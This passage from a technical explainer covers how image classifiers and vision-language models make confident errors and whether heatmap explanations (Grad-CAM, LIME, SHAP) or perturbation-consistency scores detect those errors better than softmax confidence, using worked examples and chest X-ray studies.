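| POPE (is this object in the photograph?) | 5–15% |

If half of these answers were wrong, half had above-median confidence, and confidence was unrelated to correctness, 25% would be both wrong and above the median. Without the error rate in each group, we can't say how far confidence fell short. The median also depends on the model and benchmark, so "confident" may mean a probability of 0.99 in one case and 0.7 in another. Still, a cut-off at the median would have accepted all of these errors.

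*VL-Calibration* (2026) reviewed 1,000 VLM answers by hand. Most of the confident wrong answers involved details the model had invented or misperceived, and others relied on the model's priors instead of the evidence in the image. However, the review counted any confidence above 0.40 as high, so many of these errors may have been only moderately confident.

*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a mean confidence of 0.999 on 2,000 visual questions and answered 55.6% of them correctly. This shows terrible calibration, but it doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that the confidence could not separate right answers from wrong ones. Even with every score above 0.9, right answers could still score higher than wrong ones, such as 0.9999 against 0.9990. The paper acknowledges that the near-constant confidence may come partly from how it combined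 the token probabilities of short answers.

### Class frequencies and unfamiliar images

A model's confidence also depends on how common each class was in its training data. Suppose half the X-rays used to train a network showed pneumonia, but only 2% of patients at the clinic now using it have the disease. If pneumonia looks the same in both places, correcting for this difference with Bayes' rule means multiplying the predicted odds of pneumonia by 2/98. A 90% prediction of pneumonia has odds of 9 to 1, which become 0.18 to 1, a probability of about 16%. A "no pneumonia" prediction at 85% should rise to 99.6%.

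MSP therefore ranks the first patient's prediction above the second's, although the first is probably wrong and the second almost certainly right. The network may have read both lungs well, but the rate at which lungs that look like this belong to people with pneumonia has changed. Developers who know the new rate can correct the error by subtracting 3.9 from the logit margin for pneumonia, but no one can make such a correction for an unknown shortcut.

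Anthony and Kamnitsas found that a network could be as confident on images containing unfamiliar rulers and annotations as on familiar images. They suggest that such an artefact may resemble a pattern the network learned to associate with a diagnosis, such as a patch of a certain brightness. This helps explain why discarding low-MSP predictions left a larger share of diagnoses that were correct only because of the artefact. When an artefact adds evidence for the right class, it makes the diagnosis correct and also raises its confidence above the cut-off.

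They also cite a theoretical result about networks built from ReLUs, units that leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. If an input keeps moving away from the training data in one direction, such a network eventually behaves like a straight-line function, so its logits grow roughly in proportion to the distance. In a two-class problem, a margin of 2 between the logits gives 88% confidence. At three times the distance, the margin would be about 6 and the confidence 99.8%. But pixel values have a fixed range, which limits how far a photograph can be from the training data. For ordinary images, the accidental resemblance seems the more likely explanation.

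A model can stay confident when the image no longer contains the evidence it needs. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) tested two small VLMs on photographs with six kinds of degradation. Token probability detected errors with an AUROC of up to 0.99, but under severe underexposure, accuracy collapsed without a corresponding drop in token probability. The paper recommends checking image quality separately before the model runs, which is sensible because darkness is easy to measure directly.

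### Confident errors in text models

The most detailed studies of confident errors concern language models that answer from memory, without any image. Unlike most VLM studies, they control for whether the model could have given the right answer.

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) found that models were certain of 10% to 40% of their wrong answers to general-knowledge questions they could otherwise answer correctly. They first kept questions that a model answered correctly every time, once with its most probable answer and five times with some randomness. They then put harmless text before the question, such as a student's request for help with a school project, and kept the cases where the answer became wrong. They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy.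 An answer counted as certain if it passed the threshold that best separated right from wrong answers in a sample with equal numbers of each.

A follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), used 56 realistic prompts, after a small group of raters had judged prompts of this kind to be neutral. A similar share of errors were confident, from 9% to 43% depending on the model, dataset and measure. Under realistic prompts, the base version of Mistral-7B gave wrong answers to about 5% of the questions it could answer in one dataset and 9% in another. By first-token probability, 17.6% and 39.6% of such errors were confident. Multiplying the rates gives confident errors on roughly 1% and 4% of the questions it could answer.

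Some confident errors are inevitable because no threshold perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, but these errors also recur on the same questions. Of the questions in the harder dataset that Mistral-7B got confidently wrong under at least one of two prompts, an average of 40.6% were confidently wrong under both, compared with 13.6% for equally large random samples of its errors. Random noise in the scores would not produce that much overlap.

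Simhi and colleagues also report that certainty-based methods caught many errors overall but did much worse on the confident ones. This is close to true by definition, since they had selected those errors for high certainty. The models were fairly small ones from 2024, with at most 27 billion parameters. In at least one of them, Mistral, chat training made errors more certain. About 20% of the base model's errors had a first-token probability of 0.5 or more, while about 20% of the chat version's errors had a probability of 0.9 or more.

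### Low confidence with sound reasoning

The same experiments produced many correct answers with low certainty, even on questions that the model reliably answered without the added text. In vision, the simplest case is the half-hidden cow. The animal is the right evidence, but little of it is visible. If that cow had stood on grass, the network would have been 98% confident, so removing a shortcut can lower confidence on correct predictions. Someone comparing two networks by average confidence might then prefer the one that relies on grass.

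Near-identical classes have a similar effect. The image dataset ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses". A network can identify the object correctly and still have no basis for choosing between the labels. If both are equally common, its best prediction is 50% for each, which has an entropy of 1 bit. This low confidence correctly predicts that half of the answers will be scored as wrong, but it doesn't show whether the network used the right part of the photograph.

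Label noise, meaning mistakes in the training labels, can lower confidence selectively. Suppose annotators labelled 30% of brown cows as camels but labelled every other animal correctly. The probability that best fits those labels is 70% for a clear photograph of a brown cow, with an entropy of 0.88 bits. With correct test labels, the network would be right about every brown cow and still rank them all near the bottom. If the mistakes had affected all animals equally, confidence would have fallen everywhere and the order would have changed little. (A large network may instead memorise the mistaken labels, which makes its confidence harder to predict.)

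A VLM can split its probability among several correct answers. Semantic entropy ignores differences in wording, but it still counts differences in meaning as uncertainty, even when all the answers are true. Asked what is in a photograph of a dog on a sofa, a VLM might be equally likely to answer "a dog", "a sofa" or "a living room". All three are correct, yet the semantic entropy is 1.58 bits, higher than the 1 bit for an even split between a right answer and a wrong one. A more specific question would remove most of this uncertainty without any change to the model.

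### Why more samples and more networks can repeat the error

Averaging the predictions of several networks reduces only the errors that differ between them. If each network's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the error of the average over n networks has variance σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). When ρ is 0.9, averaging five networks reduces the variance by only 8%, and no number of networks can reduce it by more than 10%.

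Suppose five networks all learned the grass shortcut and differ slightly in how they respond to the animal, with margins from 2.3 to 2.7 for the camel on grass. Their probabilities for cow range from 91% to 94% and average 92%, so the ensemble repeats the error with almost the same confidence. If two of the five had ignored the grass, each would have given cow only 27%, and the average would have dropped to 66%. An ensemble therefore helps when its members have learned different things. Different random starting weights don't guarantee this if every cow in the training photographs is on grass.

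Drawing more answers from one VLM estimates its uncertainty more precisely but adds no evidence about the image, because every answer comes from the same probabilities. If the VLM gives "cow" a probability of 98%, ten independent answers will all be "cow" 82% of the time, in which case semantic entropy will be zero. Test-time augmentation does change the image, but a small rotation keeps the grass in view, so the VLM can still rely on it.

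Voting results fit this account. *You Only Think Once* (2026) sampled eight answers to each illustrated maths problem in a set and took the most common one. This gave accuracies of 27.7%, 54.5% and 71.3% for three sizes of model. Two methods of weighting the votes by confidence changed these accuracies by between −0.3 and +0.6 percentage points. The paper's explanation is that a model may misread an axis label at the start and then calculate correctly from the misreading, so the later tokens have high probability. That is plausible, but the voting figures alone can't confirm it, because weighting also has no effect when all eight answers agree.

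On the skin and ultrasound images, Anthony and Kamnitsas compared plain MSP with the MSP of a deep ensemble and of Monte Carlo dropout with 100 passes. Across two network designs and both kinds of image, the AUROC for detecting wrong diagnoses differed from that of plain MSP by at most 0.002. Dropout needed about 100 times the computation of plain MSP to detect errors about equally well.

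## How is an explanation turned into an error check?

An explanation-based check is meant to use where in the image the evidence came from, which confidence scores don't capture. A heatmap showing that grass supplied most of the evidence for "cow" could prompt a warning about both the distant cow and the camel, even though the network was confident about both.

To get from a heatmap to a warning, developers have to produce the map, reduce it to a number, compare it with some reference for good evidence, and choose a threshold. Each step relies on an assumption. Here are the steps for a network that flags findings on chest X-rays:

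| Step | Example | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Produce an explanation | Compute a heatmap for the flagged finding | The map is faithful, so it matches what the network used |
| Reduce it to a number | Measure how concentrated the map is in one region | The number keeps whatever distinguishes good maps from bad ones |
| Compare it with a reference | Use an outline of the chest as the region | Sound evidence lies inside the outline and unsound evidence tends to lie outside |
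| Set a threshold | Warn when the concentration is low | The number relates to correctness in the same way wherever the check is used |

The check can fail if even one of its assumptions is false. Suppose a network recognises a collapsed lung by the tube that doctors insert to treat it. Because the tube lies inside the chest, even a perfectly faithful map would pass the check, but the network would still miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients.

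### Producing the map

Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP are three common ways to produce a map. Grad-CAM uses the network's internal activity. It usually starts from the last feature map, a coarse grid on which the network records how strongly each of its learned patterns, called channels, appears in each part of the image. Let Aₖ(u,v) be the strength of channel k at grid cell (u,v), and let the grid have H rows and W columns. The software first computes how much the logit of class c would rise if channel k became slightly stronger, averaged over the cells:

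αₖ = (1/HW) Σ ∂z_c/∂Aₖ(u,v)

It then adds up the channels in each cell, using these weights, and sets negative totals to zero:

L(u,v) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(u,v))

Finally, it enlarges the grid to the size of the image. In the DenseNet-121, a convolutional network that Chapagai and colleagues trained on X-rays, the grid has 10 by 10 cells and 1,024 channels. Each cell corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels, which is large compared with a small nodule. Earlier layers also mix information from neighbouring areas, so a bright cell is only a rough guide to which pixels mattered.

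LIME needs no access to the inside of the network. It divides the image into patches of similar pixels, makes many copies with random patches hidden, and runs the network on each copy. It then fits a simple formula that predicts the network's output from which patches are visible, by choosing the numbers β that minimise

Σₙ πₙ (f(xₙ) − β₀ − Σᵢ βᵢ sₙᵢ)²

Here f(xₙ) is the output for copy n, sₙᵢ is 1 if patch i is visible in that copy and 0 if it is hidden, and πₙ gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. The attribution of patch i is βᵢ. Chapagai and colleagues used 1,000 copies per explanation and made the hidden patches black.

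SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Here the players are regions of the image and the payoff is the model's score. If v(S) is the score when only the regions in the set S are visible, and there are n regions, then region i receives

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out region i. This equals the average change in the score when region i appears, over all the orders in which the regions could appear one by one. Suppose a network's score for "cow" is 0 with everything hidden, 1 with only the animal visible, 3 with only the grass visible and 5 with both. The animal adds 1 if it appears first and 2 if it appears second, so it receives 1.5. The grass adds 3 or 4 and receives 3.5. The two attributions add up to the full score of 5.

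Twenty regions form more than a million sets, so practical versions of SHAP estimate the values. Chapagai and colleagues blended each X-ray with randomly chosen X-rays from a background set of 50. For each blend, the software computed how strongly the score responded to each pixel, multiplied that by the pixel's difference from the background X-ray, and averaged the results over 100 samples.

LIME and SHAP can disagree without either having a bug. In the cow example, LIME would match SHAP's 1.5 and 3.5 if it weighted the four pictures equally. It would give 2 and 4 if it ignored the picture with everything hidden, which is the least like the original. The animal and the grass reinforce each other in this network, so there is more than one reasonable way to divide the credit. The methods also differ in what they put in place of a hidden region, and a network may react strongly to a black patch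 only because its training images didn't contain any.

*Is your explanation stable?* (2022) notes that sampling noise also makes the attributions themselves uncertain. A developer who runs LIME twice on the same X-ray may get a warning from only one of the runs. The paper adds that averaging explanations over many similar inputs makes them more stable but requires much more computation.

### Reducing the map to a number

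Chapagai and colleagues summarised each map by its anatomical enrichment, which is the share of the attribution inside a region divided by the share of the image that the region covers:

E = (attribution inside the region / total attribution) / (area of the region / area of the image)

If 64% of the attribution falls in a region that covers 40% of the image, enrichment is 0.64 / 0.40 = 1.6. Evenly spread attribution gives 1. The highest possible value for this region is 1 / 0.40 = 2.5, when all the attribution falls inside it.

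The division matters because hospitals frame the chest differently. If the chest filled 64% of the picture, an evenly spread map would also have 64% of its attribution inside the chest, and enrichment would be 1. Without the division, a tighter crop could raise the score even if the model's reasoning were no better.

Enrichment does not account for evidence against the finding, because its formula counts only positive attribution. It also does not reflect the amount of evidence, because multiplying the whole attribution map by ten leaves the score unchanged.

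During development, researchers can compare a map with a box that a radiologist drew around the finding. A deployed check has no such box, because a radiologist would have to read the X-ray to draw one. Chapagai and colleagues used another network to outline the lungs and heart, then joined and slightly enlarged the outlines to make one chest region. On average, this region contained 96% to 99% of the area that radiologists marked as abnormal, depending on the hospital, so it rarely excludes legitimate evidence. But a map centred on the wrong lung can score as well as one centred on the disease. A tighter region would catch more misplaced evidence but also give more false warnings.

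The threshold for enrichment has to come from labelled examples, because a fixed value can work very differently on different networks. At an enrichment of 1, the map is no more concentrated on the chest than an even spread would be. A check that warned below this value would almost never warn about the DenseNet. Fewer than 3% of its flagged findings fell below 1 at any of the three sites, although about half or more of the flags were wrong. The same check would often warn about the study's vision transformer, a network that processes the image as a sequence of patches, because between 21% and 51% of its Grad-CAM maps fell below 1. A later section examines whether enrichment can separate right flags from wrong ones once the threshold is set from labelled examples.

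### What the map shares with the confidence score

For many image classifiers, the heatmap and the logit are two views of the same numbers. Suppose the last stages of a network average each channel over the grid and then compute the logit of class c as a weighted sum of those averages, plus a constant b_c called the bias:

z_c = b_c + Σₖ wₖ × (1/HW) Σ Aₖ(u,v)

The order of the two sums doesn't matter, so the network could equally add up the weighted channels within each cell first. Call that total M_c(u,v) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(u,v). These totals form the class activation map, and substituting them into the formula gives

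Σ M_c(u,v) = HW × (z_c − b_c)

The map's values, summed over all cells, are proportional to the logit minus its bias. Grad-CAM produces almost the same map for such a network. Raising channel k by one in any cell changes the logit by wₖ/HW, so Grad-CAM gives the channel that weight. Its map is therefore the class activation map divided by HW, with negative values set to zero.

Suppose an image produces a two-by-two grid with values of 6 and 2 in the top row and −1 and 1 in the bottom row. The values average 2, so with a bias of 0 the logit is 2. A second image that produces the same rows in the opposite order has the same logit. If good evidence should be in the top row, the first image has 8/9 of its positive attribution there and an enrichment of 1.78, while the second has 1/9 and an enrichment of 0.22.

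Chapagai and colleagues describe the map as a spatial rearrangement of the evidence that the score already summarises, so it is not independent evidence about the prediction. Adding up the signed map would reproduce the logit, apart from a constant. The sum discards the location of the evidence, however, so location can still carry new information. Among findings that the networks flagged, they found almost no correlation between enrichment and the margin (at most 0.15 in size). This doesn't show that enrichment is useful for finding errors, because a random number would also be uncorrelated with the margin.

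The identity applies to the signed map, but most displays show Grad-CAM's clipped version, which removes negative values. Clipping can hide nearly balanced evidence, since a map with 9 units of support and 1 of opposition looks the same as a map with 9 and 8 if the support is in the same places. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes a common alternative, which shows supporting evidence in red and opposing evidence in blue.

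Whether the identity holds also depends on the network's design. The vision transformer in the X-ray study has no averaging step before its final layer, so the sum of its Grad-CAM map need not be related to the logit.

### A check that needs no reference region

An outline of the chest is possible because doctors know where chest disease occurs. For a general classifier with 1,000 classes, nobody can supply such a region for every image. Jha, Raj and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the problem by using attributions to decide which parts of the input to change. The label should survive these changes if the prediction is trustworthy. The algorithm works as follows:

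1. Compute the attribution Aⱼ of every input feature xⱼ, such as a pixel, for the predicted class.
2. Give each feature a selection probability of |Aⱼ/xⱼ| / Σₖ |Aₖ/xₖ|.
3. Make many altered copies of the input by selecting features with these probabilities and setting them to a baseline value, such as black.
4. Run the model on the copies. The confidence score is the share that keep the original label.

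The algorithm mainly changes features with high attribution. Changing the others would rarely affect the label, so nearly every prediction would look stable. Jha and colleagues argue that wrong answers on unfamiliar or manipulated images often depend on a few high-attribution features. In one example, a sticker makes a network classify a sailing boat as a banana, and masking the features with the highest attribution often restores the correct label.

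The cow and camel photographs show what this check can detect. Suppose each feature has a value of 1 and a baseline of 0, and each copy changes one feature. For the clear cow, the head and body each contribute 2 units of evidence.

| Photograph | Evidence for "cow" | Softmax confidence | Copies that keep the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cow against a plain wall | head 2.0, body 2.0 | 98% | 100% |
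| Camel on grass | animal −1.0, grass 3.5 | 92% | 22% |
| Distant cow on grass | animal 0.5, grass 3.5 | 98% | 100% |

The algorithm selects the grass in the camel photograph in 78% of copies, and the label then changes from cow to camel. This is a useful warning of an error that softmax confidence missed. The photograph of the distant cow passes the check because a little evidence from the animal is enough to keep the label without the grass. The score measures whether the label is stable, so it can't detect a correct label that depends mostly on a shortcut.

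The check can also miss a shortcut that is spread across many patches. If the camel's grass consisted of seven patches worth 0.5 each, removing any one of them would still leave a margin of 2 for cow, and every copy would keep the wrong label. The check works much better on a shortcut confined to a small area, such as a sticker.

The algorithm's selection probabilities add up to 1, so if the software decides about each feature separately, each copy will change only one feature on average. The boat illustration masks far more, the top 0.2% and 4% of attribution, so anyone reimplementing the method has to decide how much to change. Dividing by xⱼ is questionable because it estimates how steeply the score responds to a small change in the feature, while the algorithm moves the feature all the way to the baseline. With a baseline of zero and a roughly linear model, that move changes the score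 by the whole attribution. A dim pixel with a value of 0.01 and an attribution of 0.05 would be selected 2.5 times as often as a bright pixel with a value of 1 and an attribution of 2, although removing the bright one would change the score 40 times as much.

In the experiments, 70% of ordinary handwritten digits scored above 0.85, compared with 19% of pictures of clothing and 26% of unfamiliar characters. Rotating the digits lowered both the score and the network's accuracy. These results concern unfamiliar and manipulated inputs, so they are weak evidence about the mistakes a network makes on ordinary images.

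Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report on safety arguments for autonomous systems, add that someone would need to justify the assumption that the attributions are accurate. They also question whether the method would detect an unfamiliar input that lies in a stable region or has the same predicted class as the baseline. If a network classifies a black image as "night sky", blackening parts of another image with that label is unlikely to change the label. They recommend a separate guard against unfamiliar conditions.

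### Testing whether a map is faithful

Plausibility is fairly easy to measure if people have marked the right evidence. At Stanford, radiologists had outlined 520 findings on X-rays, and other radiologists had independently marked the most representative point of each. Chapagai and colleagues report that the radiologists' points fell inside the outlines 88.8% of the time. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside for 57.5% of findings with the DenseNet and 38.1% with the vision transformer. A miss might mean that the network used the wrong evidence, or that it used the right evidence and the map was wrong. Only wrong evidence is a reason to distrust the prediction, and the hit rate can't distinguish the two cases.

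Testing whether an explanation is faithful requires comparing it with the model's behaviour. *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a common measure called fidelity. Researchers remove different equal-sized sets of features and compute the correlation between each set's total attribution and the drop in the model's output. Suppose removing the grass from the photograph of the distant cow lowers the score by 3.5, removing the animal lowers it by 0.5, and removing the sky does nothing. An attribution map with these values has a fidelity of 1. A map that gives 3.5 to the animal and 0.5 to the grass looks much better to a person, but its fidelity is −0.26.

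The result depends on how researchers remove a feature, for the same reason that LIME's does. A high fidelity score means that the map predicts how the model reacts to that kind of removal, not that the model relied on good evidence. If the model relied on the grass, a map that correctly shows this has perfect fidelity.

The model-randomization test, which Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018, checks whether a saliency map depends on the network's learned weights. Researchers replace those weights with random numbers, often one layer at a time, and compute the map again. If the map barely changes, it can't depend much on what the network learned and may just show edges in the image. A related test trains a second network on shuffled labels and compares its maps with those of the original network.

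Both of Chapagai and colleagues' networks passed the first test. After the final layer was randomized, the average correlation between the new and original Grad-CAM maps was 0.03 for the DenseNet and −0.13 for the transformer. This is a weak test for the DenseNet, because its map is a weighted sum that uses the final layer's weights directly. The correlations were still low when the last block was also randomized, at −0.01 for the DenseNet and 0.15 for the transformer.

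What counts as a pass is partly a matter of judgement. In *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty*, Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye (2024) counted two explainers as passing even though their maps from a network trained on shuffled labels kept similarities of 0.25 and 0.40 to the originals, where 1 means identical. They also computed a separate map for each member of an ensemble, or for each forward pass with dropout, and measured how much the maps varied. This variation could serve as a warning without any reference region. If it reflects the quality of the explanation, it should increase as the weights become random. It did so consistently for ensembles, but the results for the other methods were mixed.

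A map that passes these tests may still not explain why the network chose one class over another. In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) computed heatmaps for a network's most probable and second most probable classes on the same image, then measured the overlap between the top 5% of pixels in each. For Grad-CAM, they found evidence that the typical overlap was below 50% on only one of four networks, a DenseNet. That evidence disappeared when they used a different layer of the DenseNet, close to its final averaging step.

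Some overlap is legitimate, because the two most probable classes are often similar, such as two breeds of terrier, and the evidence for both is the dog. But a check on location becomes unreliable if the map for the wrong breed looks like the map for the right one. One remedy is to subtract one class's map from the other's. By the class activation map identity, the sum of the resulting map is proportional to the difference between the two logits, apart from a constant, so the map shows where the winning class gained its lead. Williamson and colleagues propose a similar method, which removes from Grad-CAM's gradients the part shared with the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target. It produced distinct maps on all four networks.

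If several explainers produce similar maps, that's mild evidence that the maps are not artefacts of one method. In the X-ray study, the explainers often disagreed. On the DenseNet, enrichment from Grad-CAM correlated well with enrichment from SHAP (0.66 to 0.79, depending on the site), but LIME correlated less with either (0.06 to 0.45). On the transformer, LIME and SHAP agreed moderately (0.51 to 0.62), but Grad-CAM's correlation with them was at most 0.22. The choice of explainer can therefore strongly affect which X-rays a check flags. Even agreement isn't conclusive, because two explainers can share a weakness, such as hiding regions in ways that confuse the network.

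Researchers also test whether a map stays stable when the image changes slightly. Kiourti and colleagues object that an explainer can fail this test because the network itself is unstable. In one of their examples, noise that barely changed an image's appearance caused a network to misclassify about half of the noisy copies. A map should change when the network's behaviour changes, so they propose comparing maps only between similar images to which the network gives the same label and nearly the same logit.

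### Do more plausible maps mean better reasoning?

Developers can train a network to produce plausible attribution maps by penalising attribution outside the region that people consider relevant. If this also made the network rely on that region, a plausible map would be stronger evidence of sound reasoning. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested whether it does in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, using small pictures of clothing pasted onto photographic backgrounds. They added a shortcut to the training images: a coloured square in the corner, a background that matched the type of clothing, or a colour cast over the whole image. In the strongest version, the shortcut matched the label in 95% of images. They then tested the networks on images where the shortcut was random.

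Two of the training methods changed the heatmap directly, by penalising attribution outside the clothing or by pushing the map to match the clothing's outline. They raised the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy by at most 1.6 points. A third method instead trained the network on extra images with everything except the clothing removed. It raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average but improved plausibility less than the other two. It worked best for the corner square and the background, which masking can remove, and less well for the colour cast, which also covers the clothing.

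Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each method by its accuracy on the test with random shortcuts. The accuracy gains, including the small one from training on heatmaps, are therefore probably larger than they would be on new data.

How much the maps' plausibility improved also depended on the explainer. The training used a gradient-based heatmap, and plausibility improved most for other gradient-based methods. It improved less, and less consistently, for LIME, SHAP and a method that covers parts of the image. If the networks had fully switched to using the clothing, we would expect all faithful explainers to show it.

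Fidelity did not rise and fall with plausibility or accuracy. With a strong background shortcut, training on the isolated clothing made the network more accurate and more reliant on the clothing, but fidelity fell for all six explainers. With a strong corner square, a combination of the training methods improved accuracy, reliance on the clothing and plausibility, but fidelity still fell. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that in the second case the maps shifted towards the clothing more than the network's behaviour did.

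The images are artificial, and most classifiers in use have not been trained to produce good-looking heatmaps, so those classifiers may not show the same gap. The result matters most to a developer who plans to train a network on its heatmaps and then use those heatmaps to check its predictions. Before such training, a network that relied on the corner square could have a highly faithful map that highlighted the square, and a location check could have caught that reliance.

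## When does a second check add information beyond confidence?

A second check adds information if it still separates right predictions from wrong ones when their confidence is the same. Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions with equal confidence and gets 10 of them wrong. Here are two checks that each flag 20 of the 100:

| | Wrong among the 20 flagged | Wrong among the 80 unflagged |
|---|---|---|
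| Check A | 2 (10%) | 8 (10%) |
| Check B | 8 (40%) | 2 (2.5%) |

Check A adds no information, because a flagged prediction is no more likely to be wrong than an unflagged one. With check B, a reviewer who looks at the 20 flagged predictions finds 8 of the 10 errors. A reviewer who looked at 20 predictions chosen at random would find 2 on average.

A check that fails this test may be redundant or irrelevant. A redundant check separates right predictions from wrong ones only because it correlates with confidence. Suppose the classifier makes another 100 predictions at a lower confidence and gets 40 wrong. A check flags 20 of the high-confidence predictions, 2 of them wrong, and 80 of the low-confidence ones, 32 of them wrong. Overall, 34% of the flagged predictions are wrong, compared with 16% of the unflagged ones, which gives the check an AUROC of 0.62. But at each level of confidence, flagged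 and unflagged predictions have the same error rate.

An irrelevant check has no relation to correctness. If it flagged 20 predictions at each of the two confidence levels, with 2 wrong at one level and 8 at the other, the error rate would be 25% for both flagged and unflagged predictions. Heatmap enrichment on chest X-rays is close to this case, since it hardly correlates with the margin and is a poor guide to which flags are wrong.

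A check can have a much lower AUROC than MSP and still catch errors that MSP misses, so comparing their AUROCs can't show whether the check adds information.

### Perturbation consistency

Small, harmless changes to an image shouldn't change a trustworthy prediction. Kalita and Singh turned this idea into a score and tested whether it adds anything to confidence. Their software makes six altered copies of each image: one rotated by 2 degrees, one 10% brighter, one with 10% more contrast, one slightly blurred, one with faint noise and one compressed as a JPEG. It runs the network on every copy and computes two quantities. Label stability, S, is the share of copies that keep the original label. Confidence deviation, D, is the average change in the top probability, whether up or down. The consistency score is

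½S + ½(1 − D)

Suppose a network labels a photograph "cow" with a probability of 0.90. It also labels five copies "cow", with probabilities of 0.88, 0.86, 0.90, 0.84 and 0.92, but labels the sixth "camel" at 0.60. S is 5/6, D is 0.073 and the score is 0.88. If the network had labelled the sixth copy "camel" at 0.90, the score would have risen to 0.905, because D compares the top probabilities even when they belong to different classes. Three other versions of D, two of which avoid comparing probabilities across classes, made little difference.

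Whether a copy changes label depends on the original margin and on how far the alteration moves the logits. Let z₁ be the logit of the predicted class and γ the logit margin. The alteration adds Δ₁ to the predicted class's logit and Δⱼ to the logit of class j. Class j can overtake only if

zⱼ + Δⱼ ≥ z₁ + Δ₁, or equivalently z₁ − zⱼ ≤ Δⱼ − Δ₁

The gap z₁ − zⱼ is at least γ, because no class is closer than the nearest rival. The difference Δⱼ − Δ₁ is at most |Δ₁| + |Δⱼ|. For any two numbers a and b, (a + b)² is at most 2(a² + b²), since 2(a² + b²) − (a + b)² equals (a − b)², which can't be negative. Therefore a change of label requires

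γ ≤ |Δ₁| + |Δⱼ| ≤ √2 × √(Δ₁² + Δⱼ²) ≤ √2 × ‖Δ‖

where the displacement ‖Δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the logits. A clear cow with a margin of 4 can change label only if the displacement is at least 2.83. For a half-hidden cow with a margin of 0.5, a displacement of 0.35 can be enough. A large displacement doesn't guarantee a change, because all the logits may rise together.

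The margin is already part of the model's output, so consistency can add information only through the displacement. Kalita and Singh express this as a redundancy condition. Suppose that, among images with the same logits, the displacement is statistically independent of whether the prediction is right. Then S and D add no information about correctness beyond the logits, and no score that combines them with the logits can have a higher AUROC than the best score computed from the logits alone.

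To test this condition in practice, they sorted the predictions from each of 84 runs into ten groups by margin and used the displacement to separate right from wrong predictions within each group. The AUROC averaged 0.515 and was above 0.5 in only 37 runs. Label stability did slightly better, at 0.535. The consistency score thus has both problems, since label changes mostly repeat information already in the margin and the size of the displacement is nearly unrelated to correctness.

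It is no surprise, then, that the score did worse than MSP on ordinary images:

| Networks | MSP | Consistency score | Label stability alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, pretrained, with a new final layer | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Transformers, pretrained, with a new final layer | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Trained from start to finish on CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.781 |

The gap of 0.057 for the convolutional networks has a 95% confidence interval of 0.043 to 0.073. The score took 8 to 15 times as long to compute as a single pass. Adding label stability to a model that already used MSP and the margin changed AUROC by 0.001. Label stability did not make it easier to find confident errors, for which a second check would be most useful. Among predictions with an MSP of at least 0.90, it had an AUROC of 0.508, compared with 0.773 for the margin.

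Averaging the probabilities from altered copies can still be useful. On the networks trained on CIFAR-10, the average confidence over mirrored and slightly shifted copies had an AUROC of 0.939, against 0.920 for MSP. This doesn't contradict the redundancy condition, because that condition compares consistency with the best possible use of the logits, and MSP is only one use. Averaging may give a better estimate of the probability that the prediction is right. In a separate group of 13 networks, both scores had the same AUROC, 0.865.

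Kalita and Singh also use the flip inequality to certify that a prediction is stable without altering the image. They measure √2 times the largest displacement for each of 1,000 unlabelled images, set a threshold near the 95th percentile of these values, and certify any new image whose margin exceeds it. If the new images come from the same source, the chance that an image is certified and then changes label is at most 5%, and it averaged 0.02% in the experiments. Predictions were correct for 98.9% of the certified images, which made up 23% of the total, and for 82.6% of the rest. But the certificate is only a cut-off on the margin, so it adds no information about correctness beyond the margin itself.

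### When the image itself distorts confidence

The redundancy condition can fail when an alteration removes something in the image that inflates confidence, such as random noise. On noisy versions of CIFAR-10 images, average MSP exceeded accuracy by 0.38. The consistency score beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11 AUROC on the four types of noise that Kalita and Singh tested. A score based only on the blurred copy did better still, with an AUROC of 0.878 compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so it is likely to change a prediction that depended on the noise and less likely to change one that depended on the object.

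Consistency was about 0.04 worse than the margin on images that were already blurred. Across all 19 types of corruption, it was slightly worse than MSP (0.828 against 0.835). Someone who wants the benefit under noise therefore has to know when to rely on consistency. The study tried to learn this from labelled examples, by fitting a model that combined consistency with confidence:

| Labelled examples used for fitting | Gain in AUROC under noise |
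|---|---|
| The same type of noise | +0.13 |
| All other corruptions, including other types of noise | +0.067 |
| All other corruptions, without any noise | +0.002 |
| Unaltered images only | +0.009 |

The gain from adding consistency nearly disappeared when the examples contained no noise. When the test images were blurred and the examples included no blur, adding consistency lowered AUROC by 0.046.

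In an adversarial attack, the attacker computes a tiny change to each pixel that pushes the network towards a wrong answer, often with very high confidence. The next table gives AUROCs for telling unaltered images from attacked ones. The "reversed MSP" column is one minus the MSP AUROC, which is the result of treating high confidence as a sign of attack.

| Largest change to a pixel | MSP | Reversed MSP | Consistency score |
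|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.370 | 0.630 | 0.829 |
| 4/255 | 0.105 | 0.895 | 0.800 |
| 8/255 | 0.023 | 0.977 | 0.726 |

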